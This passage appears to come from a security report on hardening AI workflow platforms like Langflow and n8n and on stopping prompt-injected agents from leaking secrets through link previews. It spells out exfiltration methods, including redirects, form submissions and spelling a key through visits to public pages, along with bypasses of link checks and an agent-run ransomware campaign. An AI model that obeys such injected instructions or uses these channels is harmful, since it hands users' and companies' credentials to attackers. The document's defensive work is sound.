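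The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes confirmed compromises. It attributes to ARTEX users the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes a compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers that gave access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations.

The connection to Langflow is weaker, partly because the target was a decoy. Posts reproduced by Intruder report that someone using an IP address in Microsoft's findings also attacked VulnCheck's decoy through CVE-2025-3248, targeted the AI and cloud keys stored there, and found a way to decrypt them. That fits the campaign's focus on secrets. But attackers rent servers and share proxies, so one shared address doesn't prove that the same people carried out both sets of attacks.

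Other posts on the same page summarise a July 2026 Sysdig report on JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation in which an agent got in through the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-3248 and encrypted AI models' saved states and training data. One post adds that the agent repaired a failed step in 31 seconds. The encryption is the most serious damage anyone has connected to a Langflow flaw, though the posts don't identify a victim.

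ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 control panels on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, most of them after the removal. The figure counts reachable servers on the attackers' side. A panel that changes address counts twice, and many panels belong to researchers or companies testing their own systems.

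### Why a data leak leaves little trace

Cato reported no use of ReLeak outside research, and no victims were known when Microsoft's earlier Copilot flaws became public. This is only limited reassurance, because victims cannot easily notice such an attack.

An intruder on a Langflow server starts programs, writes files and contacts unfamiliar machines. A leak through a link preview may leave only a long link in the victim's chat history, which no one would search for unless they already suspected a leak.

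If the address contained a key, the victim may notice when somebody uses it. An investigator then has to work out how a valid key leaked and came to be used from an unfamiliar location. Exposure on GitHub, where the attackers in the ARTEX campaign found their keys, would be a more obvious explanation than a chatbot's link from weeks earlier.

The usual sources of evidence would miss the leak as well. Internet scans only count servers. Decoy servers catch attackers who try every address they can find, but an attack like ReLeak starts with an email to a particular company. CISA's definition of exploitation may also keep such leaks out of the KEV catalogue.

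A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence when the attacks are hard to detect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers are using a certain method. If people would detect and report such attacks 90% of the time, a lack of reports lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but data leaks through URLs are surely closer to the second case than code execution on a server is.

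These leaks may really be uncommon. Microsoft can search its own server logs, including Bing's, and Salesforce said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access after the Slack AI case. Attackers also have easier ways to steal keys, as the Langflow decoys show. But both companies were judging their own products, and attackers may try other methods if the easier ones stop working.

Planted data can reveal a leak that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained web addresses and fake credentials that existed nowhere else. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and tried the Amazon credentials. Dragos attributes this to compromised providers and careless handling of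 data, not to link previews, but the same method would work on a company's own agent. If someone uses a fake key that only the agent could read, the company knows that the key has leaked, but not how.

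## Defences for platforms that run code

A planted key can reveal a break-in only after it has happened. To prevent one, the operator of a Langflow, n8n or Flowise server can install updates, restrict who can reach the server, isolate the code it runs, and limit the credentials and network connections available to that code. Only updating removes a known flaw, but the other measures make flaws, including unreported ones, harder to reach or less damaging.

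### Updates and incomplete fixes

An update can fix any class of flaw, but only as far as the developers have understood it. Updating was the only remedy IBM offered for the two critical Langflow flaws of October 2026. The Hacker News reports that IBM described one flaw in the October bulletin as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", so operators who had installed the earlier fix were still exposed.

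Langflow's developers also revised their fix for the path traversal flaw that exposed the signing key. According to CrowdSec, the first fix, in version 1.7.1, checked whether the path of the requested file began with the path of the permitted folder. Comparing paths as plain text is unreliable because "pictures-old" also begins with "pictures". Version 1.9.0 compares whole folder names instead. CrowdSec doesn't report that anyone got past the first check, so the second fix may have been only a precaution.

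Upgrading an older Langflow server doesn't always turn off automatic login. If the operator's settings file contains LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true, that line overrides the safer new default, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*.

Operators postpone updates partly because new versions break workflows. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0, now in early access, removes more than 30 older nodes, and published workflows that use any of them won't activate after the upgrade. n8n provides a report that lists the affected workflows in advance.

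CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) suggested two stopgaps for operators who couldn't immediately install the fix for CVE-2026-25049, an escape from n8n's expression filter. They could let only fully trusted people edit workflows, and they could restrict n8n's system privileges and network access. The agency warned that neither fully removes the risk.

### Fixes written by language models

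An operator who can't wait for the developers might ask a language model to write the fix. Ma and colleagues tested how well this works on the 116 flaws in LiLCVE. They paired each of five repair tools with each of four models, and gave each of the 20 pairs a description of the flaw but no information about the real fix.

A repair counted as successful only if the software still built, blocked every attack in the security tests and passed every test of its normal functions. The security tests included variations on the published exploit, so a patch that stopped only that exploit failed. For flaws that need a model to trigger them, the researchers replayed fixed examples of harmful model output, so these tests measured whether the surrounding code handled such output safely, not how likely a model was to produce it.

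On average, the pairs repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and about 37% of the conventional flaws in AI software. These were the best results for each model on the first group:

| Model | Repair tool | Flaws that need a model | Conventional flaws in AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenHands | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-agent | 48.8% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-agent | 34.1% | 48.0% |
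| GPT-4o | AutoCodeRover | 14.3% | 20.0% |

(AutoCodeRover works only on Python projects, so its percentages cover fewer flaws.)

Flaws in which software runs model-written code were among the easier ones to repair. GPT-5.2-Codex with OpenHands repaired 15 of 20 of these flaws. Of the 20 pairs of a model and an agent framework, 15 repaired none of the flaws in how software displays a model's output, though there were at most four of those to repair.

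The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left part of the attack open. Other patches stopped the attack but broke something else. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran database queries that a model had written, and one kind of query could create files on the server. A repair tool's patch blocked dangerous words, but it also blocked harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had instead made the database refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded. The tool's failed patch has the same weakness as the human-written filters in n8n and Flowise.

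These rates probably understate what current models can do, because better models have come out since the study. They could also be too high for newly discovered flaws, because the flaws in LiLCVE date from 2023 to 2025 and have public fixes that the models may have seen in training. Even at a success rate of 54%, an operator would need good tests to tell a working patch from a bad one. A model's patch is a reasonable stopgap until the developers release their own.

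### Login and network access

Langflow tells operators never to expose its ports directly to the internet. It recommends turning off automatic login and putting the server behind a reverse proxy with its own login. A reverse proxy is a separate server that receives each request first and passes on only the permitted ones. Its login also protects endpoints where Langflow's developers left out the login check. In 2025, strangers could send code to the validation endpoint regardless of the superuser's password, and a login at the proxy would have stopped them.

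Operators should also check who can register. LANGFLOW_ENABLE_SIGNUP, which is on by default, lets anyone who can reach the server create an account. The account stays inactive until a superuser approves it, unless the operator has turned on LANGFLOW_NEW_USER_IS_ACTIVE. An operator who turns that on to add colleagues faster could also let in strangers. Langflow's default cross-origin rules still accept requests from any website. An operator can limit this by setting LANGFLOW_CORS_ORIGINS to the addresses that need access.

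n8n can require two-factor authentication for every user, but N8N_MFA_ENFORCED_ENABLED is off by default, according to n8n's *Security*. Turning it on protects against stolen passwords. It does little against a forged login cookie, because the attacker never uses the login page.

If only employees use the server, the operator can put it behind a VPN, a private connection into the company's network. That doesn't work for a webhook or a public form, which outsiders must be able to reach. LevelBlue's *Ni8mare on Automation Street* recommends exposing only the addresses that outsiders need and restricting the rest. With this arrangement, an attacker could still have used Ni8mare to read files through a public form and forge an administrator's cookie. But the attacker couldn't have reached the editor to use the cookie, so the exploit chain should have ended there.

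### Separate processes, containers and virtual machines

n8n's task runners are on by default since version 2.0, but n8n's *Task runners* lists "internal" as the default value of N8N_RUNNERS_MODE. In that mode the runner shares n8n's machine and system account, an arrangement that n8n's *Set up task runners* calls "insecure by design". To give the runner its own container, the operator has to choose "external" mode.

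External mode limits the harm from a sandbox escape but does not prevent the escape. NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail* describes a flaw in the runner's JavaScript sandbox that might have let an account holder reach other tasks on the same runner, even in external mode. Those tasks can contain customer data.

External mode requires one more container, or one for each worker if n8n runs several. The operator also has to keep the runner's version matched to n8n's. n8n says skipping external mode to save money is reasonable only on an isolated server with trusted or mock data. n8n has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it.

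n8n's *Harden task runners* adds further restrictions for the container. The operator can run it under an unprivileged account, make its files read-only, and choose an image without a command shell. A Linux security profile can also stop code from reading the environment variables of other processes in the container. None of this helps with n8n's expressions, which 2.x versions evaluate in the main process.

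Langflow's equivalent setting, LANGFLOW_SANDBOX_BACKEND, is "none" by default, so code runs inside the Langflow process. According to Langflow's *Sandbox backends*, the built-in alternative runs code in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. A microVM isolates code more strongly than a container, but it needs hardware virtualisation, which some rented servers don't offer. If the microVM isn't available, Langflow blocks the code from running, which is the right choice for a security setting.

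Langflow's sandbox isolates only the Python Interpreter component and an older Python tool. Langflow's *Block custom components* explains that code in custom components runs inside the server process while Langflow builds the flow, before any sandbox is involved. An operator who turns on the sandbox but lets every user write components therefore leaves the easier way to run code on the server unprotected.

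The remaining option is to put the whole platform in a container or virtual machine. Langflow's *Security* makes operators responsible for this isolation, because the software doesn't separate its users from one another or restrict their access to the disk and network. The same approach would have helped with Flowise's CSV Agent, whose model-written programs ran with the permissions of the Flowise process. But it protects only the rest of the machine, because the platform's keys and credentials are inside the container with the attacker's code.

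### Nodes and components that run commands

NODES_EXCLUDE lists the nodes that n8n won't load. By default, according to n8n's *Nodes*, it contains the Execute Command node and the Local File Trigger node, which starts a workflow when a file changes. An empty list enables every node, so an operator's list evidently replaces the default. An operator who wants to exclude a third node as well as these two would therefore have to list all three.

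Operators of n8n 1.x have to exclude the Execute Command node themselves. According to Docker Scout's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8*, when n8n published an advisory about the node, it recommended disabling the node but changed no code.

n8n also has NODES_INCLUDE, a list of nodes to load. It takes more work, because users must ask for each node they need, but a new node that can run commands stays off until someone allows it. Operators can also set rules for individual projects, though n8n's *Blocking nodes* recommends NODES_EXCLUDE for nodes that must never run.

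Community nodes, which outside developers publish, need the same attention. n8n 2.x lets users install unverified community nodes by default. Version 3.0 turns off N8N_UNVERIFIED_PACKAGES_ENABLED, and unverified nodes already on the server stop loading.

n8n's documentation gives conflicting defaults for some related settings. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, Code nodes can't read environment variables and the file nodes can open only one folder. The reference page for the same settings lists the first protection as off and the second as blank. An operator can avoid the question by setting N8N_BLOCK_ENV_ACCESS_IN_NODE and N8N_RESTRICT_FILE_ACCESS_TO explicitly.

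By default, only superusers can write custom components in Langflow 1.13.2 and later. LANGFLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENT_ADMIN_ONLY controls this default, which also applies to existing servers once they are upgraded. A stricter setting, LANGFLOW_ALLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENTS=false, blocks custom code and the built-in components that execute code for everyone. Langflow describes the stricter setting as a beta feature that shouldn't be an operator's only safeguard.

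When a visitor runs a public flow, the Langflow server now replaces the code stored in the flow with its own copy of each component and refuses any component it doesn't recognise. This is safer than the incomplete denylist that Langflow used before. An operator can turn this protection off by setting LANGFLOW_ALLOW_PUBLIC_CUSTOM_COMPONENTS=true, and any user who can publish a flow can then let strangers run the code in it.

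Disabling nodes breaks an exploit chain that depends on them, but not one that ends in a sandbox escape.

### Few and short-lived credentials

If an attacker takes over the platform, the damage they can do depends largely on the credentials it stores. A workflow that adds events to one calendar doesn't need access to a company's whole Google account. The operator usually has to limit that access in Google's settings, because the platform stores whatever credential it receives. Narrow permissions take time to set up, and someone has to widen them when the workflow needs more access.

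The platform's own keys can also be too powerful. A Langflow API key has the rights of the user who created it, so a key that a superuser makes for a website chatbot has superuser rights. With LANGFLOW_API_KEY_SOURCE=env, every program that connects shares one key with superuser rights. Giving each application its own ordinary account is safer.

Upgrades can also widen access. On n8n's Enterprise plan, projects can use external secrets, which n8n fetches from a separate store. Version 3.0 gives every project editor access to these secrets by default. A company that had restricted this access must create custom roles before it upgrades.

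Short token lifetimes help when a thief steals tokens and uses them later. Langflow's *JWT authentication* gives default lifetimes of one hour for access tokens and seven days for refresh tokens, whereas the old automatic login token lasted a year. But one attacker tried a planted Amazon credential ten seconds after taking it from a decoy, and an intruder who is still on the server can renew any token that the platform can renew. Limiting what each credential can do is therefore more useful than shortening its lifetime.

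### Egress filtering

Egress filtering mainly limits what attackers can do after they get in. Remote access tools and mining software, like those on the Langflow decoys, usually need outgoing connections, and a filter that permits only known services would block most of them. An attacker can still receive data in the reply to their own request, as Sunkavally did by putting a command's output in an error message.

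n8n's built-in check has a different purpose. According to n8n's *SSRF protection*, N8N_SSRF_PROTECTION_ENABLED stops workflows from contacting internal addresses, such as other machines on the private network or the service from which a cloud server gets its own credentials. It allows all other addresses unless the operator blocks them, so a workflow can still send data to an attacker's website. n8n tells operators to rely on firewalls first and treat this check as an extra layer.

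A post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) describes how n8n's function for importing workflows could reach internal addresses. n8n released a fix on 5 May 2026, but it works only if the operator turns on a check that is off by default. The researcher found that version 2.28.2 was still vulnerable by default in late June. n8n declined the report, and nobody had issued a CVE, although the CVE rules generally count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities.

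Turning the check on wasn't always enough either. GitLab's *GHSA-vhf8-cg2h-cg3p* (2026) describes how n8n's MCP Client node skipped the check when sending requests, so an account holder could read replies from internal services. Langflow's developers had made a similar mistake when they put permission checks at individual endpoints. A firewall outside the server applies to every connection, and it still works if an attacker has taken over n8n and can ignore its rules.

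Filtering outbound traffic is hard for a workflow platform because it has to contact other services. Each new integration may need a change to the list of permitted services, and an attacker could still send data through one of them, such as GitHub. Filtering is easier for a separate code runner, since most calculations don't need network access. Langflow's sandbox has settings to block network access or permit only certain domains, and Langflow won't run the code if the sandbox can't enforce those settings.

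### Why a patched server can remain open

Updating the platform fixes the vulnerability that let an attacker read the signing key, but it doesn't change the key, so logins forged with the stolen key still work. CrowdSec therefore advises operators to upgrade first and then replace the key. If they replaced the key before upgrading, an attacker could read the new one too.

Langflow uses LANGFLOW_SECRET_KEY to encrypt stored credentials and, by default, to sign logins. It provides a script that re-encrypts the credentials with a new key, but this isn't enough if someone has already decrypted them. A stolen OpenAI key, for example, still works after it is re-encrypted or deleted from Langflow, so the operator has to revoke it at OpenAI and create a new one.

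Turning off automatic login has the same limit. It stops Langflow from giving new sessions to strangers but doesn't revoke the sessions and API keys they already have. Replacing the signing key should invalidate the old session tokens, but the operator has to delete the API keys separately because they are stored in the database.

n8n has two layers of keys, and its rotation feature replaces only one. The data encryption key encrypts credentials, and the instance key (N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY) protects the data encryption key. A thief who has the instance key and can get a new copy of the database can decrypt the replacement as well. Existing credentials also keep their old encryption until someone next updates them.

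n8n has no command for changing the instance key on an existing database. n8n instead describes an 11-step move to a new server and a new database. The export includes workflows and credentials but not users, projects or the history of past runs. LevelBlue advises operators to rotate n8n's encryption keys "where feasible", which is a much bigger job than it sounds.

### Steps for a server that may have been compromised

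LevelBlue recommends treating confirmed exploitation of Ni8mare as a compromise of the whole environment, including the connected systems. Combining its advice with n8n's procedure gives a sensible order for any of these platforms:

1. Disconnect the server from the network, but don't delete it. Save its logs and a copy of its disk, which may show what the attacker read.
2. Cancel the stored credentials at the services that issued them. Start with any that can create further credentials, such as cloud administrator keys.
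3. Build a new server with a fixed version, an empty database and new keys. The attacker may have left programs on the old one.
4. Copy the workflows across and compare them with versions from before the exposure. Look for unfamiliar workflows, command nodes and added steps that send data out. n8n leaves imported workflows unpublished, so there is time to review them.
5. Enter the replacement credentials on the new server only. An intruder could read them on the old one.
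6. Recreate the user accounts and API keys that are still needed.
7. Search the logs of the connected services for use of the old credentials.
8. Reopen the server, starting with the editor and ending with public forms and webhooks. Then delete exported credential files and any backups that the investigation doesn't need.

n8n's procedure replaces the outside credentials in step 10, after the import. That is convenient if the operator is replacing a key as a precaution. If an attacker may already have the credentials, they remain usable throughout the move, so cancelling them first is safer. The drawback is that every workflow stops at once. A company that can't accept this could replace the most powerful credentials immediately and the others one service at a time.

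Doing all this for every suspicion would be excessive. If complete logs show that nobody sent a request to the vulnerable endpoint, updating may be enough. But those logs should be on another machine, because an intruder can alter the server's own records. One intruder on VulnCheck's decoys switched off the audit log.

### Which defences work against which flaws

"Limits" in the table means that the flaw can still work but does less harm or reaches fewer people.

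| Defence | Missing permission checks | Exploit chains and sandbox escapes | Model-written code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Stops known flaws, if the fix is complete | Stops known flaws, if the fix is complete | Stops known flaws, if the fix is complete | Testing and broken workflows |
| Requiring login on the platform | Stops attacks through automatic login, but not through endpoints that skip the check | Stops strangers if the attack needs an account | Stops strangers, except on public chatbots | Managing accounts |
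| Keeping the server off the public internet | Stops direct attacks from outside | Stops direct attacks from outside, except through public forms and webhooks | Stops direct attacks from outside, except through public chatbots | A VPN or proxy, and fewer public features |
| Running code in a separate container or virtual machine | No effect if the code runs in the main process | Limits escapes from the separate runner, but not from n8n's expressions | Limits the damage if the model's code runs there | More containers, or hardware virtualisation |
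| Disabling nodes and custom components | Limits what an intruder can use | Stops chains that need the disabled node | Stops attacks through the disabled feature | Lost features |
| Few and short-lived credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Set-up and maintenance |
| Egress filtering | Limits theft and downloads of malware | Limits theft and downloads of malware | Limits theft and downloads of malware | A list that changes with each integration |
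| Replacing keys after a theft | Stops further use of stolen keys | Stops further use of stolen keys | Stops further use of stolen keys | Downtime, and a new server for n8n |

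## Defences against data leaving in links and automatic requests

The direct way to stop data leaking through link previews is to turn previews off for messages that an agent writes. Updating n8n or isolating its code does not prevent these leaks. Slack, Telegram, Teams and Discord all have a preview setting, but different people control it in each app, and some settings may only hide the preview while the app still requests the link.

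### Turning previews off

In Slack, the developer of the app that posts a message controls its link previews with two settings, unfurl_links for pages that are mostly text and unfurl_media for images, video and audio. If both are false, Slack doesn't request the links in the message. Turning off only text previews would probably still leak data because, according to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers must fetch every link to find out which kind of content it leads to. Slack now advises developers to consider turning off both settings for messages from a language model.

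The two settings apply to one message at a time. An agent's software may post replies, error notices and scheduled reports from different parts of its code, and each part has to set them. It is safer to send every message through one function that always sets both.

Slack's documentation is inconsistent about whether links are previewed by default. It says that Slack previews all links in messages from users and apps, but in one of its examples, a text link from an app gets no preview unless the developer requests one. Slack's bot visited the page in Embrace The Red's test with a plain link, so a developer who relied on the example might mistakenly leave the settings unchanged. A missing preview is weak evidence of safety because Slack fetches the link before deciding what to show. Slack also omits previews for unrelated reasons, such as when a message has more than five links.

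Slack members can turn link previews off for themselves by unticking two boxes in their preferences, according to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*. But colleagues in the same channel may still have previews on, so Slack presumably fetches the link anyway.

Telegram also lets developers disable the preview for a message. Anyone who runs an OpenClaw agent can turn previews off by adding "linkPreview: false" to the Telegram part of OpenClaw's configuration file. PromptArmor reports that data stopped reaching its test site after this change. When previews are on, Telegram previews the first link in the text unless the developer names another, according to Telegram's *linkPreviewOptions Class Reference*, so an attacker who splits a secret over several links may need several messages.

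Teams administrators can turn off link previews with the "URL previews" setting in the policies they assign to users, according to Microsoft's *Manage messaging policies in Teams*. Microsoft doesn't specify whether a user's policy covers messages that a bot sends to that user, and Copilot Studio on Teams was one of the pairs that leaked data in PromptArmor's test. If the policy does cover bots, turning off the setting also removes previews from links that colleagues send one another.

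A bot's developer can mark a Discord message with the SUPPRESS_EMBEDS flag. Discord's *Message Resource* describes the flag as leaving embeds, Discord's term for previews, out of the delivered message. It is unclear from that description whether Discord's servers still visit the link.

| App | Setting | Who can change it | Does it stop the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | unfurl_links and unfurl_media, both false | The developer of the app that posts | Yes, according to Slack |
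| Slack | Two boxes in the preferences | Each member, for their own view | Probably not |
| Telegram, with OpenClaw | linkPreview: false | Whoever runs the agent | Yes, in PromptArmor's test |
| Teams | URL previews in a messaging policy | An administrator | Unclear for messages from bots |
| Discord | SUPPRESS_EMBEDS | The bot's developer | Unclear |

Anyone who runs an agent can settle the unclear cases by having it post a link to a web server they control, then checking the server's log for a request. Each test needs a new URL, because Slack may load a repeated one from its cache.

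Egress filtering on the agent's server helps when the agent itself opens a web page from that server, as Rovo did with its web tool. It can't replace the preview settings, because Slack's servers fetch link previews and the employee's browser fetches images in a chat window. In those cases, the company has to check the link before Slack's servers or the browser can fetch it.

### Four links and three checks

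Take again the Slack chatbot that can read web pages and look up customer records. Its developer has left previews on, and instructions hidden in a web page tell the model to send out a customer's API key. The attacker could have the model write any of these:

- a link to the attacker's own site, with the key in the address
- a link to a well-known site that forwards visitors elsewhere, with the attacker's address and the key inside it
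- a link to an online form on a well-known site, which stores the key as a response that the attacker can read
- a series of links to ordinary pages on the attacker's blog, one for each character of the key

The simplest defence is to remove every link from the chatbot's replies. This stops all four if ordinary program code does it. Telling the model not to write links is weaker, because the attacker's text may override the instruction. The code also has to recognise every way of writing a link, which Microsoft's filter failed to do in EchoLeak. Removing links makes some agents much less useful. For example, if a research assistant can't link to its sources, employees have no quick way to check its answers.

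The chatbot's software can remove every link except those to a list of permitted domains, such as the company's own site and a few well-known services. This blocks direct links to an attacker's site, but a link that redirects there through a permitted site gets through because its address starts with a permitted domain. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites such redirects as one reason not to rely on a list. The other is that a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without reading them.

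A more careful checker could request the permitted address and read where it forwards visitors, without visiting that second address. This works for redirects, but with a service like Bing's image search, which fetches the attacker's address itself, the checker's own request would cause the leak.

An attacker can get around a list of permitted domains without a redirect if one of those domains hosts online forms. Willison (2026) describes a case in which Superhuman's email assistant leaked a user's emails through an image address on a Google domain that the product permitted. Google Forms, on the same domain, saves data sent in a web address, so the attacker only had to create a form and read the responses.

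OpenAI checks the whole address, not just the domain. Its crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If there is no match, OpenAI's software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

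This stops the first three links in the example, including the two that begin with a trusted domain, because no public page would have contained an address with that customer's key in it.

The same rule also flags some harmless links. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search whose address includes the user's city. The user may be happy to share their city, but it is personal information, and software can't easily tell a helpful search from data theft, so asking the user is reasonable. ChatGPT also asks about every link to a site whose owner has told OpenAI not to catalogue it.

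### Spelling out a secret with public pages

The series of blog links can get past OpenAI's check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the trick, which Rehberger first published in 2023 and OpenAI acknowledges. The attacker needs 36 pages that the crawler has already recorded, one for each letter and digit. The hidden instructions assign a page to each character, and the model opens the pages in the order that spells the key. No address contains any part of the key, but the attacker can read it from the sequence of visits.

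Leaking a key of 50 lower-case letters and digits takes 50 visits if each page stands for one character. If the attacker has 1,296 pages (36 × 36), each can stand for a pair of characters, and 25 visits are enough. Smaller amounts of information take fewer visits, and a single visit to one of two pages can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The trick is unreliable in practice because requests can arrive out of order, and a browser may keep a copy of a page and not request it again, so the attacker would miss a repeated character. Rehberger suggests making it less reliable still by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. An attacker could respond by preparing a separate set of 36 pages for each position in the key. A 50-character key would need 50 × 36 = 1,800 pages, but the agent would not have to visit any page twice, and the order of the visits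 would no longer matter. Limiting how many pages an agent may open on one site would restrict the leak more directly, although it would also interrupt some genuine research.

Willison reports that researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's web-reading tool, which could follow links in the pages it fetched. Anthropic fixed the leak by no longer letting the tool follow those links. A link copied unchanged from a web page can't contain the user's data, but the agent's choice of which link to open can still reveal it. The fix removes that choice, but it also stops the agent from browsing from one page to the next.

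| Link | Remove all links | Permit listed domains | Permit addresses already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's site, with the key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A trusted site that forwards visitors | Stopped | Gets through, unless the check covers redirects | Stopped |
| A form on a trusted site | Stopped | Gets through | Stopped |
| Public pages that spell the key | Stopped | Stopped, unless the blog's host is on the list | Gets through, slowly |

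Most developers can't use OpenAI's method for a Slack chatbot because they don't have a record of the public web. For a chatbot with a narrow job, a list of exact allowed addresses, such as the pages of the company's own help site, gives much the same protection. The developer still needs to turn off link previews, in case the check misses a link written in an unusual way.

A link check also has to cover every part of a product. Rehberger says OpenAI added its first link check in December 2023 but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps, and that he found ways around the version on the website. He calls the current method a significant improvement, but still sees a risk that some OpenAI developers won't know about it when they build new features.

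### What Lockdown Mode turns off

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further by removing most of the features that make requests. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for organisations such as large companies and schools, and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Individuals can turn it on in their security settings, and administrators assign it to members of managed workspaces.

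With the mode on, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages and doesn't contact the live site. This should also stop an attacker from spelling out a secret with public pages, because reading OpenAI's copy leaves no entry in the attacker's log. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what else users give up:

- Answers may not show images, though users can still upload and generate them.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is off.
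- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can work on files that the user uploads.

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks connected apps from contacting outside services or making changes where this conflicts with its protections. Search results may be out of date or missing. These limits would matter little to someone who mainly edits documents, but they would make ChatGPT much less useful to a journalist following a story. OpenAI intended the mode for executives and security teams and considers it unnecessary for most users. Users can turn it off for a single chat when a task seems worth the risk, which is convenient but leaves that chat unprotected.

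These limits don't depend on recognising an attack, but hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data leaks. The Hacker News reported one way around it, using HTML previews, and OpenAI fixed this in September. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Connected apps are the largest gap in managed workspaces, because administrators decide which ones stay available. OpenAI advises them to let an app write or post only if they are confident that no untrusted person can see the effect. Link previews make that hard to judge. If ChatGPT posts in a private Slack channel, only colleagues can read the message, but Slack's preview request may still carry the message's contents to an outsider. Email can have the same problem. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to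 the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when displayed. Administrators therefore need to check what the receiving app does with a message, as well as who can read it.

### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

Lockdown Mode mostly removes the agent's ability to send data out. The other two parts of the trifecta are private data and untrusted content.

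Untrusted content is hard to remove from the Slack chatbot. Even if the developer stopped it from reading web pages, customer records may contain text that strangers wrote, such as a support request or a company name. Removing private data is more practical. The company could run one chatbot that reads the web but has no access to records, and another that reads records but never opens web pages. Employees would have to combine the answers themselves, and pasting text from a website into the second chatbot would bring the danger back.

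A less drastic option is to restrict what the agent may do partway through a conversation. Willison quotes a paper on design patterns for agents, which proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Under this rule, the chatbot could start with access to customer records and the web. As soon as it opened an outside page, its software would block further record lookups and remove links from its replies until the employee started a new conversation. This would protect the records but frustrate an employee who needs both the records and the web for one task.

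There may be no single developer who can apply such a rule. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and tools that are reasonable on their own can be dangerous together. Even one tool can be dangerous by itself. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Users who assemble their own agents have to notice the danger themselves, and many won't.

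### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control is a finer version of the same idea. Software labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts, so reading one private record doesn't have to disable the whole agent. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two such systems. Fides labels data for confidentiality (who may see it) and integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source), and enforces the labels while the agent runs. Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle.

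Either approach could stop the attack on the Slack chatbot. If an employee asked for a summary of a web page, CaMeL's plan would be to fetch the page and summarise it. Text on the page could change the summary but couldn't add a step that looks up a customer's key. With Fides, the model might look up the key, but the key's label would keep it out of any message to an outside site.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a check works better than asking the model to be careful. They studied a slightly different danger, in which someone tries to extract the owner's secrets from a personal agent through ordinary-looking requests. In one attack, the attacker asks the agent to tidy a list of true and invented facts about a person. The agent reveals which facts are true by refusing to delete them.

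An earlier defence gave the model detailed written rules for checking identity and consent. With these rules, the model leaked 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks the defence's developers had found, but 43.8–75.6% under the three new ones. The rules applied when someone requested information, and the model didn't treat tidying a list as a request.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, decides outside the agent's model when to check for leaks. It labels each sensitive record with its owner and inspects every action that writes or shares something. If a protected record might be involved, a separate model call compares the record with the proposed output. That call doesn't include the conversation, so the attacker can't instruct that model directly.

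Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It scored 72.4% for completing ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the five defences that Shim and colleagues compared it with. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-tidying attack extracted 34.7% of the items under one of those other defences and none under FlowSeal. The 3.5-point loss in task completion is modest for so large a reduction in leaks, but the comparison is with other defended agents, so it doesn't show how much FlowSeal would lower the score of an agent with no defence.

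The results also don't show that FlowSeal would stop a link-preview attack. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection, which they think could make an agent give out data without the defence running. A label check can also easily overlook a preview. The chatbot's reply goes to an employee who may be allowed to see the customer's key, so a check that considers only the recipient would let the message through. Unless previews are turned off, the software would have to treat any link that Slack will fetch as a message to the owner of the linked site.

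Tracking is also harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because the model doesn't just copy data. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that a tracker must also follow data that the model rewords, data that influences its decisions, and data that it stores in memory and uses in a later session. For example, the addresses of the blog pages that spell out a key have no text in common with it, but the key determines which pages the agent opens.

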